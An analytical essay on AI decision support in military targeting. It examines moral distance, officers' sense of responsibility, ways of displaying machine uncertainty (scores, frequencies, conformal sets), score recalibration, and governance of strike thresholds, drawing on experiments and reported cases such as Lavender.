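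Officers may also defer to the machine because they want moral distance from the decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe moral buffering as a self-serving tendency to make decisions in ways that reduce guilt. On this view, an officer follows the machine partly because she will feel less guilty if the target turns out to be a civilian. Better information about the machine's accuracy would not remove that motive.

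For experimental support, Cummings relies mainly on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. About 35% refused to continue to the end when the victim was in another room, and 60% refused when the victim was in the same room. Refusals reached 70% when participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate, though Cummings gives this as the figure for when the victim was in sight. These differences came from what participants could see, hear and touch. Milgram did not test what happens when a number represents the victim.

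Renic and Schwarz rely on the history of colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American war in Vietnam, though they stress that they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead. An army medic said that this created "a real incentivizing of death", and soldiers came to treat almost anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a possible enemy. This is good evidence that a number can corrupt decisions about killing. But the comparison with confidence scores is limited, because the body count was an incentive to kill and a confidence score is an estimate of who someone is. Many of the soldiers could also see the people they shot. A commander who demands a certain number of targets a day is a closer modern parallel to the body count.

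### What officers have said

The best-known testimony about moral distance comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender in Gaza. He said Lavender made mass strikes easier because "the machine did it coldly", according to a Guardian report cited in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

Ynetnews reports his remark in different words and with more context. He said that everyone had lost people on 7 October, that the machine operated objectively, and that this made it "easier on us". He also considered it more reliable than a soldier on the ground. He may have meant that using the machine kept him from feeling that he was killing people, which would be moral distance. He may also have meant that he no longer had to worry about whether grief was distorting his judgment, which would be a reason to trust the machine, whether or not that trust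 was justified.

His remark was about the whole system, including its speed and apparent objectivity, so it doesn't show what the score contributed. Another Lavender user said he had "zero added value as a human", which describes how little he did but doesn't show whether he felt indifferent or ashamed.

Killing could come to feel easy even before machine confidence scores existed. Barack Obama said in 2020 that the machinery of the American drone programme "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that it "isn't target practice". Frequent strikes, an established procedure and physical safety may be enough to make killing feel routine.

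### Experiments on feeling responsible

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) measured the sense of responsibility directly in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play a drone pilot and decide whether to attack groups of enemies. In some scenarios, an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. In others, it would remove a threat to allied troops but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and in some blocks they received an AI recommendation after reading the scenario. After deciding, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

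| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.22 |
| With AI | 69.11 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 |

The AI's advice and the shorter deadline both lowered participants' ratings of their own responsibility by a statistically significant amount. The AI's advice lowered the rating by about six points, two and a half times as much as the deadline did. But six points is only 3% of the 200-point scale, and participants with AI advice still felt largely responsible. They were also rating themselves in a military academy, where they may have thought that a good officer should claim full responsibility.

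The advice may have affected participants' feelings without affecting how often they attacked. They attacked in 60% of the morally difficult scenarios, 96% of the clear cases for attack and 2% of the clear cases against it. The paper reports no effect of AI on these rates. However, if the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes holding fire, it could have changed many individual decisions without changing the average.

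The design's biggest gap is that nobody received advice from a human. People may feel less responsible whenever somebody else contributes to a decision, and they may be right to. An officer who decides with an analyst can reasonably say that the decision was not hers alone. Participants felt slightly less responsible with machine advice than with none, but the experiment does not show that this effect is specific to machines.

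*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, used a similar task but added obviously wrong recommendations. AI assistance made cadets and officers more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable advice, and they again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time. Time pressure did not make them follow the wrong advice more often. When the AI was wrong, they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may help only when an officer can see the mistake. A plausible score of 94 for a civilian would give her no reason to stop relying on the AI and decide for herself.

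The preprint's abstract also omits whether the people who felt least responsible were the ones who followed the bad advice. The lower sense of responsibility could therefore be a side effect of using the AI that doesn't affect what people do.

A civilian experiment comes closer to showing that people use machines to avoid guilt. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. The lower transfers are hard to explain by selfish people choosing the AI more often, because participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve it. Still, keeping money is very different from approving a killing, and an officer whose army requires her to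 use a system has not chosen it to avoid guilt.

### Who other people blame

An officer may feel less responsible and still get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

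An operator can have very little control over an automated weapon. In the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Investigators could say that an operator had failed to stop the missile, although he could hardly have known that he should.

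The public may be more forgiving of drone operators. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public. They varied the machine's autonomy and asked how much respondents blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians. Blame fell as autonomy rose. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be too small to protect an operator from public anger.

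This result doesn't refute Elish. She is concerned with people who are formally in charge but have little real control, and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is in that position. The public might see the officer as the decision-maker for pressing the button, even if the software did nearly all the work of selecting the target. The surveys also measured the blame that outsiders assign, which can differ from what an officer feels or what a court decides.

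### Could coldness protect civilians?

Moral closeness can be dangerous too. The roboticist Ron Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons would not seek revenge or get angry or scared, according to a summary quoted in *War criminality* (2022) by Article 36, a group that wants to prohibit some of these weapons. *Black Box Warfare*, the study of Israeli military personnel, found that vengefulness predicted approval of strikes. A fixed rule against striking anyone who scores below 90 could stop a grieving officer from killing a man who scores 60.

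Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst violence in history was cold and systematic. Their reply is strongest when the person who sets the rules is angry. A vengeful officer can misjudge only the files she reviews, but if a vengeful commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the software will systematically apply the new threshold to everyone on the list. In the hypothetical example used for Gaza, that change added 5,000 names, 750 of them civilians.

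Many civilian deaths also have little to do with anger. Renic and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Larry Lewis that found human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Calmer officers might have made the same mistakes. Software that identifies people more accurately could have prevented some of them, but this is an argument for accuracy, and it would hold even if the software made officers feel more distant.

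Officers who approve strikes may need some emotional distance. Cummings accepts that police officers, doctors and soldiers need it to do their jobs. Other writers hope that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe is wrong. An officer who approves lawful strikes for months may judge the next file better if she isn't losing sleep over the last one. But distance becomes harmful if it stops her from noticing that the evidence in a file is weak.

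Numerous accounts describe drone crews feeling close to their targets and suffering psychological strain, even though they kill from very far away. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge these accounts and say that dehumanisation in the American drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and less among those in combat. The crews' distress is evidence that a screen doesn't always create moral distance, but it doesn't show that the crews made better decisions. It also suggests that what the screen shows matters, since a crew may watch a man with his children while an analyst elsewhere handles only his phone number.

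A recorded probability could increase an officer's sense of responsibility. If the file records "0.91, based on phone records", an investigator can ask her why she thought phone records were enough. Her decision is harder to question if the file contains only "assessed to be a member". Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. The benefit came from having to explain themselves, so a recorded score would probably have little effect if no one asked about it.

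### One strike, three kinds of evidence

Suppose an officer must decide whether to approve a strike on a man in a house. In each of the following cases, the man is 90% likely to be a fighter, the same two bystanders are likely to die, and the officer has no time for further checks.

If an officer deciding whether to approve a strike has only a score of 90 and a threshold of 90, she doesn't see the man being targeted, a rule seems to settle the decision, and she can blame the software. She also has no one to ask about possible doubts.

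Much of the supposed moral distance is present without a machine. If a colleague who is right nine times out of ten tells the person approving a strike "it's him", she still doesn't see the target, and she can blame the colleague. She can question the colleague, who may hesitate, but sharing the decision could also make her feel less responsible. Research on social loafing, which Cummings cites, finds that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group.

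Human advice can be as persuasive as a machine's on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a three-month study of 62 American cadets, about half moved towards a utilitarian choice after advice, whether it came from a robot or a human. A doctoral dissertation by Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar influence in moral dilemmas. Neither result shows how responsible people felt, but they give some reason to doubt that only a machine can take over part of an officer's decision.

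If she watches the man on live video, she may find it harder to approve the strike. That could be because she sees him as a person, or because the video shows a child in the yard and she learns that the strike could do more harm. For a fair comparison, she would need to know about the child in all three cases. Video can also mislead her, as it misled staff in Mosul who saw men opening a gate and took this as a sign that the compound was guarded.

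The comparison suggests that whether officers can see the man on screen may matter more than whether they see a confidence score. An officer who sees a score beside live video of the man could feel closer to him than one who reads a typed report without a score.

None of these studies has isolated the effect of a confidence score on moral distance. Salatino and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice. The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* shows that its scenarios were built from percentages, such as the risk of civilian casualties, so participants may have seen numbers both with and without the AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used labels without scores, and left future experiments to test whether people shift blame onto the machine when the stakes are higher.

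Lushenko writes that claims that drones dehumanise their targets have not been empirically tested. In his team's earlier surveys, public support for drone strikes was highest among respondents who weren't given details such as the target's skin colour, sex or location. This fits the idea that people find it easier to support killing someone they know little about. His team has since surveyed Americans and Israelis, varying whether the target is described in words or shown in pictures and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. He gives no results yet, and the design he describes doesn't vary a confidence score.

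The closest test of the effect of numbers points the other way. When Friedman and colleagues replaced words such as "likely" with percentages, members of the public became less willing to support a drone strike. The study measured support, not responsibility, so people might have felt more distant and still been more cautious. To separate the two, researchers could give officers files containing the same facts from the same analyst, with "very likely" in some and "90%" in others, and ask both whether they approve the strike and how responsible they feel. A third set of files attributing the "90%" to a program would show whether the machine adds anything to the effect of the number.

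## Ways of showing uncertainty to the person who decides

The same estimate can look very different to an officer depending on how the screen presents it. Suppose a model scores a vehicle in a drone picture at 87% for "missile launcher", 9% for "fuel tanker" and 4% for "crane truck", and that these scores are well calibrated. Here are three ways to show the result:

| What the screen shows | What the officer may ask |
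|---|---|
| Missile launcher, 87% | Is 87% enough? |
| Of 100 test vehicles with scores like these, 87 were launchers, 9 were fuel tankers and 4 were crane trucks | Where did the test take place, and does this vehicle look like one of the other 13? |
| Missile launcher or fuel tanker | What would tell the two apart? |

She can answer the first question by comparing 87 with the threshold, without looking at the vehicle again. The second question is about the test and the model's mistakes in it. The third gives an analyst something to look for, such as launch tubes or a hose. But the third display doesn't show how likely each answer is, so it would look the same if the tanker's score were 49%. The questions in the table are plausible guesses, because the experiments on these formats measured people's answers, not what they asked first.

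### Percentages, words and frequencies

A percentage takes up little room, and people rely more on advice that comes with a high one. A high percentage may also make them more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

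Verbal bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" avoid the false precision of "87%" when engineers have tested a model on only a few cases. However, if "high" starts at 85%, scores of 86% and 99% look identical, and two officers may understand the word differently. Printing the range beside the word gives both officers the same definition, but it still doesn't distinguish 86% from 99%.

A third option is a frequency, such as "of 100 such cases, 12 were civilians". *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites research showing that people understand uncertainty better from frequencies than from percentages, especially if they are not good with numbers. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues used frequencies but did not compare them with percentages. The evidence therefore suggests that frequencies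 are easier to understand, but it doesn't show that they would help officers make better decisions about strikes.

A frequency is also misleading unless it counts real cases. If engineers tested the model on 40 similar vehicles and 35 were launchers, an officer who reads "87 of 100" can't tell how small the test was. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 74% to 95%. "35 of 40" is just as short and lets her see why she should be careful.

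### Bars, dots and trends

Gardony and his colleagues tested two graphic displays on active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29 of the soldiers. Each soldier had to decide whether an approaching figure wore friendly or enemy camouflage. A box surrounded the figure, and in some rounds a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely he was to be an enemy. For a 75% likelihood, the software filled three quarters of the bar or eight of the ten dots.

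Neither display clearly reduced errors overall, although Gardony and colleagues had expected both to help and the dots to help most. For distant figures whose camouflage was unambiguous, the displays may have hurt performance. Soldiers who saw only the box were careful about answering "enemy". By the paper's estimates, about 18% of those answers were wrong, compared with 38% of "friendly" answers. With the dots, 33% of "enemy" answers were wrong. For the bar, the paper gives 39%, but its margin of error runs from 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.

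These estimates are rough, and the ranges for the box and the dots overlap. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the aid more when they could not see the target well. That would make sense if the aid's view of the target were clearer than theirs, but its readings were also least accurate at long range.

Another option is to show how confidence changes over time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested continually updated confidence with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group stalled less often, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a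 response that wasn't working.

The experiment doesn't show whether the trend itself helped or whether a single up-to-date number would have done as well. Pilots could also see how the aircraft responded and correct their mistakes, which an officer can't do after a strike. A trend could still be useful before a strike. If two vehicles are both scored 87% likely to be launchers, there is more reason to doubt the score that fell from 97% as the drone came closer than the one that rose from 60%. But a rising score may mean little if the model keeps counting near-identical pictures as new evidence.

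In a related experiment on aircraft icing, Sarter and colleagues compared displays that showed pilots the situation with displays that showed them what to do. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than with no aid, especially with commands and in unfamiliar conditions. This is a reason to label the vehicle "possible launcher" rather than "recommended target", particularly early in a war, when most conditions are unfamiliar.

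### "Unknown" as an answer

A percentage can also combine different kinds of doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four problems. The evidence about an object may be imprecise, the evidence may belong to a different object nearby, sources may conflict, or the object's identity may not be on the list of possibilities. The article argues that software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person using it.

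Each problem calls for a different response. If the evidence is imprecise, an officer may need a sharper picture. If two vehicles have crossed paths, the officer may need an analyst to trace the vehicle's movements. If the vehicle is a concrete pump and the model can identify only launchers, tankers and cranes, a sharper picture may raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. An "unknown" label with the reason beside it would help in all these cases.

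The label needs that reason because people may otherwise read it as "probably hostile". But the label may also cover friendly soldiers, as it did with the aid that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested.

### Sets of possible identities

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers and limits how often the sets leave out the right one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the standard version, which would work like this for vehicles:

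1. Engineers choose an error rate, here 5%, and collect confirmed examples that the model did not train on, here 99 vehicles.
2. For each vehicle, they subtract the model's score for the correct label from 1. If the model scored a real launcher at 0.87 for "launcher", the result is 0.13. A high result means the model gave the right answer a low score.
3. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the cutoff, because 95% of 99 + 1 is 95. Suppose it is 0.92.
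4. For a new vehicle, the software lists every label whose result is 0.92 or less, which means every label with a score of at least 0.08.

The vehicle in the example scored 0.87 for launcher, 0.09 for tanker and 0.04 for crane truck, so its set is "launcher or tanker". The method works because, if the new vehicle comes from the same mix as the other 99, the result for its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. That result therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cutoff.

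If the engineers accepted a 10% error rate instead, they would use the 90th result. If that result were 0.70, a label would need a score of at least 0.30, and the screen would show only "missile launcher". Whoever chooses the error rate therefore helps decide whether the officer sees any doubt about this vehicle.

Like calibration, the 95% is an average over many vehicles and not a guarantee about any one of them, a distinction that Hullman and colleagues say some researchers have missed. Because it is an average, the sets may be less reliable in towns than in open desert. The 95% guarantee also fails if the new vehicles differ from the ones engineers used to set the cutoff.

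*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends that experts look at pictures for which the method lists more than one label. In one picture of a traffic accident, the lighting made the scene resemble a fire, and the method listed both "fire" and "traffic collision".

Sets are less informative when there are only two labels. If the choice is "fighter" or "civilian", the set will normally contain one label or both, so a man whose set only just excludes "civilian" looks the same as one whose set easily excludes it. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) describes a finer measure, the coverage level at which a second label enters the set. For the vehicle above, that level is between 90% and 95%.

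Still, a set containing both "fighter" and "civilian" expresses doubt in a form close to the legal rule on civilian status. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that sets suit cautious decision makers who prepare for the worst possibility. An officer who held fire whenever the set included a civilian identity would be following this approach. Firing whenever the set contained only "fighter" would be a mistake, because such a set doesn't rule out doubt.

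### Whether sets help people decide

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects, emotions in online comments, and types of names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets, which were usually smaller. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

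People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. They were not consistently faster. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with the sets tended to do worse than people working alone.

No one in that trial saw the model's scores, so it doesn't show whether sets are better than percentages. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, made that comparison with 599 people, who labelled pictures from a list of 1,000 categories. Some pictures were ordinary, and the researchers had altered others with heavy blur, snow or frost. On the altered pictures that were easy for the model, people were right 89.6% of the time with one label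 and a percentage, and 79.5% with a set. On the hard ones, sets did better than percentages:

| Hard altered pictures | No advice | One label and score | Ten labels and scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of about 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets of about 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On these pictures, people were less accurate with a single label and a percentage than with no advice. This is a serious objection to the standard military display in bad weather. In the second row, people did no better with the sets than with no advice. An officer can't use a list of 91 identities, and a targeting program that produced one should show "unknown" instead. The participants were members of the public labelling everyday objects, so the percentages themselves won't apply to soldiers looking at vehicles.

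### Judging before seeing the score

Another approach is to change when people see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, had to click to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

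| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Three delayed designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People followed its suggestion | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| People chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The delayed designs helped, but people still did much better on these questions without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting. When the AI's confidence was low, adding "The AI is X% confident" to the immediate suggestion made no significant difference either.

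Other experiments confirm that judging first is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard the robot, and they still changed their answers in most disagreements. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) partly explains this with its finding that each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer went with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. A first judgment probably protects an officer who has seen good evidence, but an officer who is guessing will readily change her answer.

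Recording officers' first judgments also lets investigators count how often they changed their minds after seeing the score and, where the truth is later known, check whether the changes were improvements.

Even if the score is hidden, an officer whose files all come from the machine's list knows that the machine selected each person as a target. The army could mix in files that the machine did not select, but reviewing them takes time.

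### Written reasons and evidence against the target

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgments, and some procedures require a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews similar designs for AI. It reports that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken, though they found the most effective designs frustrating. The review seems to be describing *To Trust or to Think*, but that paper's published results do not include a prompt to consider why the AI might be mistaken, so the evidence for this prompt is weaker than the review suggests.

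*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment on a task closer to targeting, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to force reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. Predicting whether someone is dangerous may be too uncertain for a pause to help, because the person judging has no clear evidence to think about.

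A written reason is likely to help only if the officer can't simply restate the score, as in "meets the threshold", which shows nothing about the officer's judgment. A colleague can check a specific claim such as "launch tubes visible at 14:05". Even then, officers who write hundreds of reasons may start to copy old ones.

Showing the strongest evidence against a target's identification would give the officer something specific to check. For the vehicle scored at 87%, the screen might show a picture of a fuel tanker of the same length that parked in the same place on Tuesday. She could compare the two pictures in seconds. Quick checks matter because *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone.

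This design has a weakness, because somebody or something must find the counter-evidence. If the same model searches the same records, it may miss whatever misled it before, and the message "no contrary evidence found" would then reassure the officer for no good reason. A search by another analyst using a different source would be better, but slower.

### Fewer wrong acceptances, more wrong rejections

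A display that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more advice, both wrong and correct. It is harder to help people tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance.

In the meal experiment, overall accuracy was almost the same whether the AI's suggestion appeared at once (56%) or after a delay (57%). The delayed designs did much better when the AI was wrong, but by a rough calculation from those averages, accuracy when the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. In 100 questions, the delayed designs prevented about four wrong acceptances and caused about four extra mistakes on questions where the AI was right.

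Warnings can have the same drawback, as Li and colleagues found when they told people that an AI was overconfident. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings about AI errors reduced a biased AI's effect on people's decisions. An army would need to measure both kinds of error to know whether a warning is worth giving.

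Explanations are even less dependable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations increased acceptance of incorrect recommendations. Zhang and colleagues found that showing people how each personal detail had contributed to an income prediction had no noticeable effect on whether they trusted the model in the right cases. Rezaeian and colleagues found that some explanatory features raised clinicians' stress. An explanation such as "long vehicle, cylindrical load" sounds convincing but fits a tanker truck as well as a launcher.

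Users' preferences are not a reliable guide to which display works best. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more or liked the design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants in the study by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues were willing to pay about the same for every display, even though their accuracy differed greatly from one display to another.

A design that leaves overall accuracy unchanged can still be worthwhile if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals. But when the software warns that civilians may be present, wrongly rejecting the warning does more harm than wrongly accepting it, because the civilians could be killed. A sensible design would therefore make the officer stop and justify her decision when she approves a strike or overrides a warning, and let her refuse a strike with one click.

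### Designs that fit into a minute

The soldiers in Gardony's study took 3.3 seconds on average to respond, so people can use a percentage, a bar or a row of dots under severe time pressure. But these displays may not improve their decisions. A short set of possible identities, such as "launcher or tanker", is just as quick to read, and it can work even if the officer doesn't stop to think about it. The software could block quick approval whenever the set contains more than one identity or an "unknown", and send the case to an analyst, though some real launchers would escape during the delay.

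An officer with only a minute to decide can also make her own judgment before seeing the score if the evidence is a picture. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and civilians identified aircraft within seconds, before seeing any advice. An officer can't assess a folder of phone records that quickly, so hiding the score would only make her guess first. Showing her a single piece of counter-evidence is practical if she can check it at a glance, as with the two pictures of the tanker.

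A 30-second wait would take up half of a one-minute review, though the officer could spend it looking at the vehicle. Writing a useful reason would probably take most of the minute, and officers working under a quota would soon fall back on a stock phrase. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza leave time for little more than reading the screen. If the officer only has to confirm that the target is a man, she won't learn from any of these displays whether he is a fighter.

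## Keeping scores calibrated and thresholds fixed

A clear display still misleads an officer if the score is wrong or somebody has quietly lowered the threshold. Engineers can correct scores that are too high, but they need recent cases in which the truth is known. A threshold should be easier to control because a person chooses it and can write it down.

### Correcting a model's scores

Recalibration adjusts the scores of a model that engineers have already trained. One common method, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, is temperature scaling. For a model that only decides whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, it could work like this:

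1. Engineers collect vehicles that the model did not train on and whose identity they have confirmed. Suppose the model gave 100 of them a score of 0.90.
2. They find that the model was right about only 80 of the 100, so the score should have been 0.80.
3. They convert both figures to odds. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1.
4. They find the power that turns 9 into 4, which is about 0.63. The "temperature" is 1 divided by this power, or about 1.6.
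5. They raise the odds of every score to the same power. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.95, 0.90 becomes 0.80, and 0.70 becomes 0.63.
6. They check the corrected scores on a second set of confirmed vehicles, because a correction tends to look good on the cases they used to fit it.

Real test sets contain many different scores, so engineers choose the power that fits all of them best. The result is still an estimate, because with 100 cases the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a journalist whom the model ranked above every courier will still be at the top of the list.

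Recalibrating the scores changes what any threshold means. If the commander keeps the threshold at 90, a vehicle now needs an original score of about 97 to reach the officer. If he lowers it to 80, the officer sees the same vehicles as before, but the lower threshold reveals how little certainty the army had been requiring. An army therefore has to track the model version and the threshold together to keep the required certainty fixed.

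### Why war leaves few confirmed cases

Recalibrating confidence scores would need hundreds of cases in which the target's identity has been established, but an army may never find out whether the man it killed was a fighter. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. A joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

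The dead whom staff can identify may also be a misleading sample. Suppose an army targets and kills 300 people, of whom 210 are fighters and 90 are civilians, so 70% of the targets were correct. Because the armed group publishes death notices for its members, staff identify 126 of the fighters but only 18 of the civilians. Among the identified dead, 88% are fighters. If staff also count every unidentified person as a fighter, the figure rises to 94%. Engineers who recalibrated the model on either figure would make its scores too high. If most identifications came from families' complaints instead, the scores could end up too low.

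An army learns even less about people it does not strike. If the threshold is 90, nobody has a reason to investigate a man who scores 85, so engineers can't check whether 85% of such people are fighters. When a commander lowers the threshold to 80, officers start approving strikes on people who score between 80 and 90, a range nobody has tested in that war.

Engineers could avoid both problems by drawing a random sample of people from every range of scores and having analysts investigate them thoroughly, whether or not the army plans to strike them. Investigating 200 people at ten hours each would take one analyst about a year, which a large army could spare. But the analysts could still repeat old mistakes if they relied on the same records as the model.

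Opponents also change their behaviour. Suppose 60% of fighters and 6% of civilians change phones often, so the habit multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by ten. Fighters who learn this may keep their phones longer, while the war forces more civilians to replace theirs. If 20% of each group now change phones often, the habit is no longer evidence that someone is a fighter, but an unchanged model will still give higher scores to people who have it. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that some adversaries are skilled at deception and manipulating data. They also note that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

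### Limits on where and when to use a score

Engineers can reduce these problems by testing a model separately for each region and period. Suppose it is right about 190 of 200 confirmed cases in the north and 35 of 50 in the south. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is 95% in the north and 70% in the south. Separate tests need more cases, though. With only 50 cases in the south, its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

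Another remedy is to give each test an expiry date. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to specify the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and to adjust or end its use when conditions change. They also recommend frequent or even continuous certification of the units that use it. An expiry date would enforce this, because the score would disappear unless somebody renewed the test. A new sensor, a mass evacuation or a new definition of "fighter" could invalidate a test before it expires.

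When conditions differ from those tested, the software could show "not tested here" instead of a score. The US Navy already restricts a more dangerous function in a similar way. Its Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships, can fire autonomously, but Probasco and colleagues write that crews enable autonomous firing only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. The decision to hide a confidence score should depend on facts such as the place, date, sensor and weather. The model's own confidence is a poor guide because, in the tests with simulated cloud, it stopped separating right answers from wrong ones.

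At the start of a war, such a rule could hide most scores just when commanders want more targets, so they would probably resist it. But that is also when they have the least reason to trust the scores.

### The threshold as a command decision

Better calibration doesn't stop a commander from accepting less certainty. For that, an army needs rules about who may change the threshold and ways to find out whether officers are still checking. Some of the measures in this table have precedents, but there is little public evidence of how they work in targeting:

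| Measure | Failure it addresses | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| A named commander sets the threshold | Staff lower it to meet a quota | American commanders have similar limits for expected civilian harm |
| A written reason | Nobody weighs the two kinds of error | Having to justify decisions reduced errors in a flight simulator |
| A log of every change | Nobody can later date or explain the drift | Probasco and colleagues recommend routine logging of how systems are used |
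| Corroboration from outside the model | The model's own data are wrong | Israel reportedly required it for Lavender, then cut it back |
| Labels on machine findings | A commander mistakes a score for an informant's report | Maven marks detections on the operator's screen, but Israeli intelligence reports reportedly had no such labels |
| Planted false targets | Reviewers approve everything | Airport X-ray screening uses them, but there is no public example for strikes |
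| Monitoring of approval rates and review times | Reviewers' standards slip | No public example for strikes |
| A cap on targets per reviewer | Reviews get shorter as lists get longer | No public example for strikes |

The person who sets the threshold should not also be under pressure to produce targets. A commander responsible for both can meet a quota by lowering the threshold, as an Israeli officer said his team did on days without enough highly rated targets. One solution would be to let local staff raise the threshold but require a higher headquarters to lower it.

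The threshold need not stay the same for a whole war. Probasco and colleagues want forces to be ready to adapt software settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. A log makes it possible to tell a deliberate change from drift. An entry might record that a general lowered the threshold in one district from 90 to 85 on 14 March, and why. It would also state that the change would add 2,000 names, about 250 of them civilians if the scores were calibrated, and the general would have to sign that estimate. The entry should also record the model version, the definition of a fighter and the corroboration required, because changing any of these can weaken the standard even if the threshold stays at 90.

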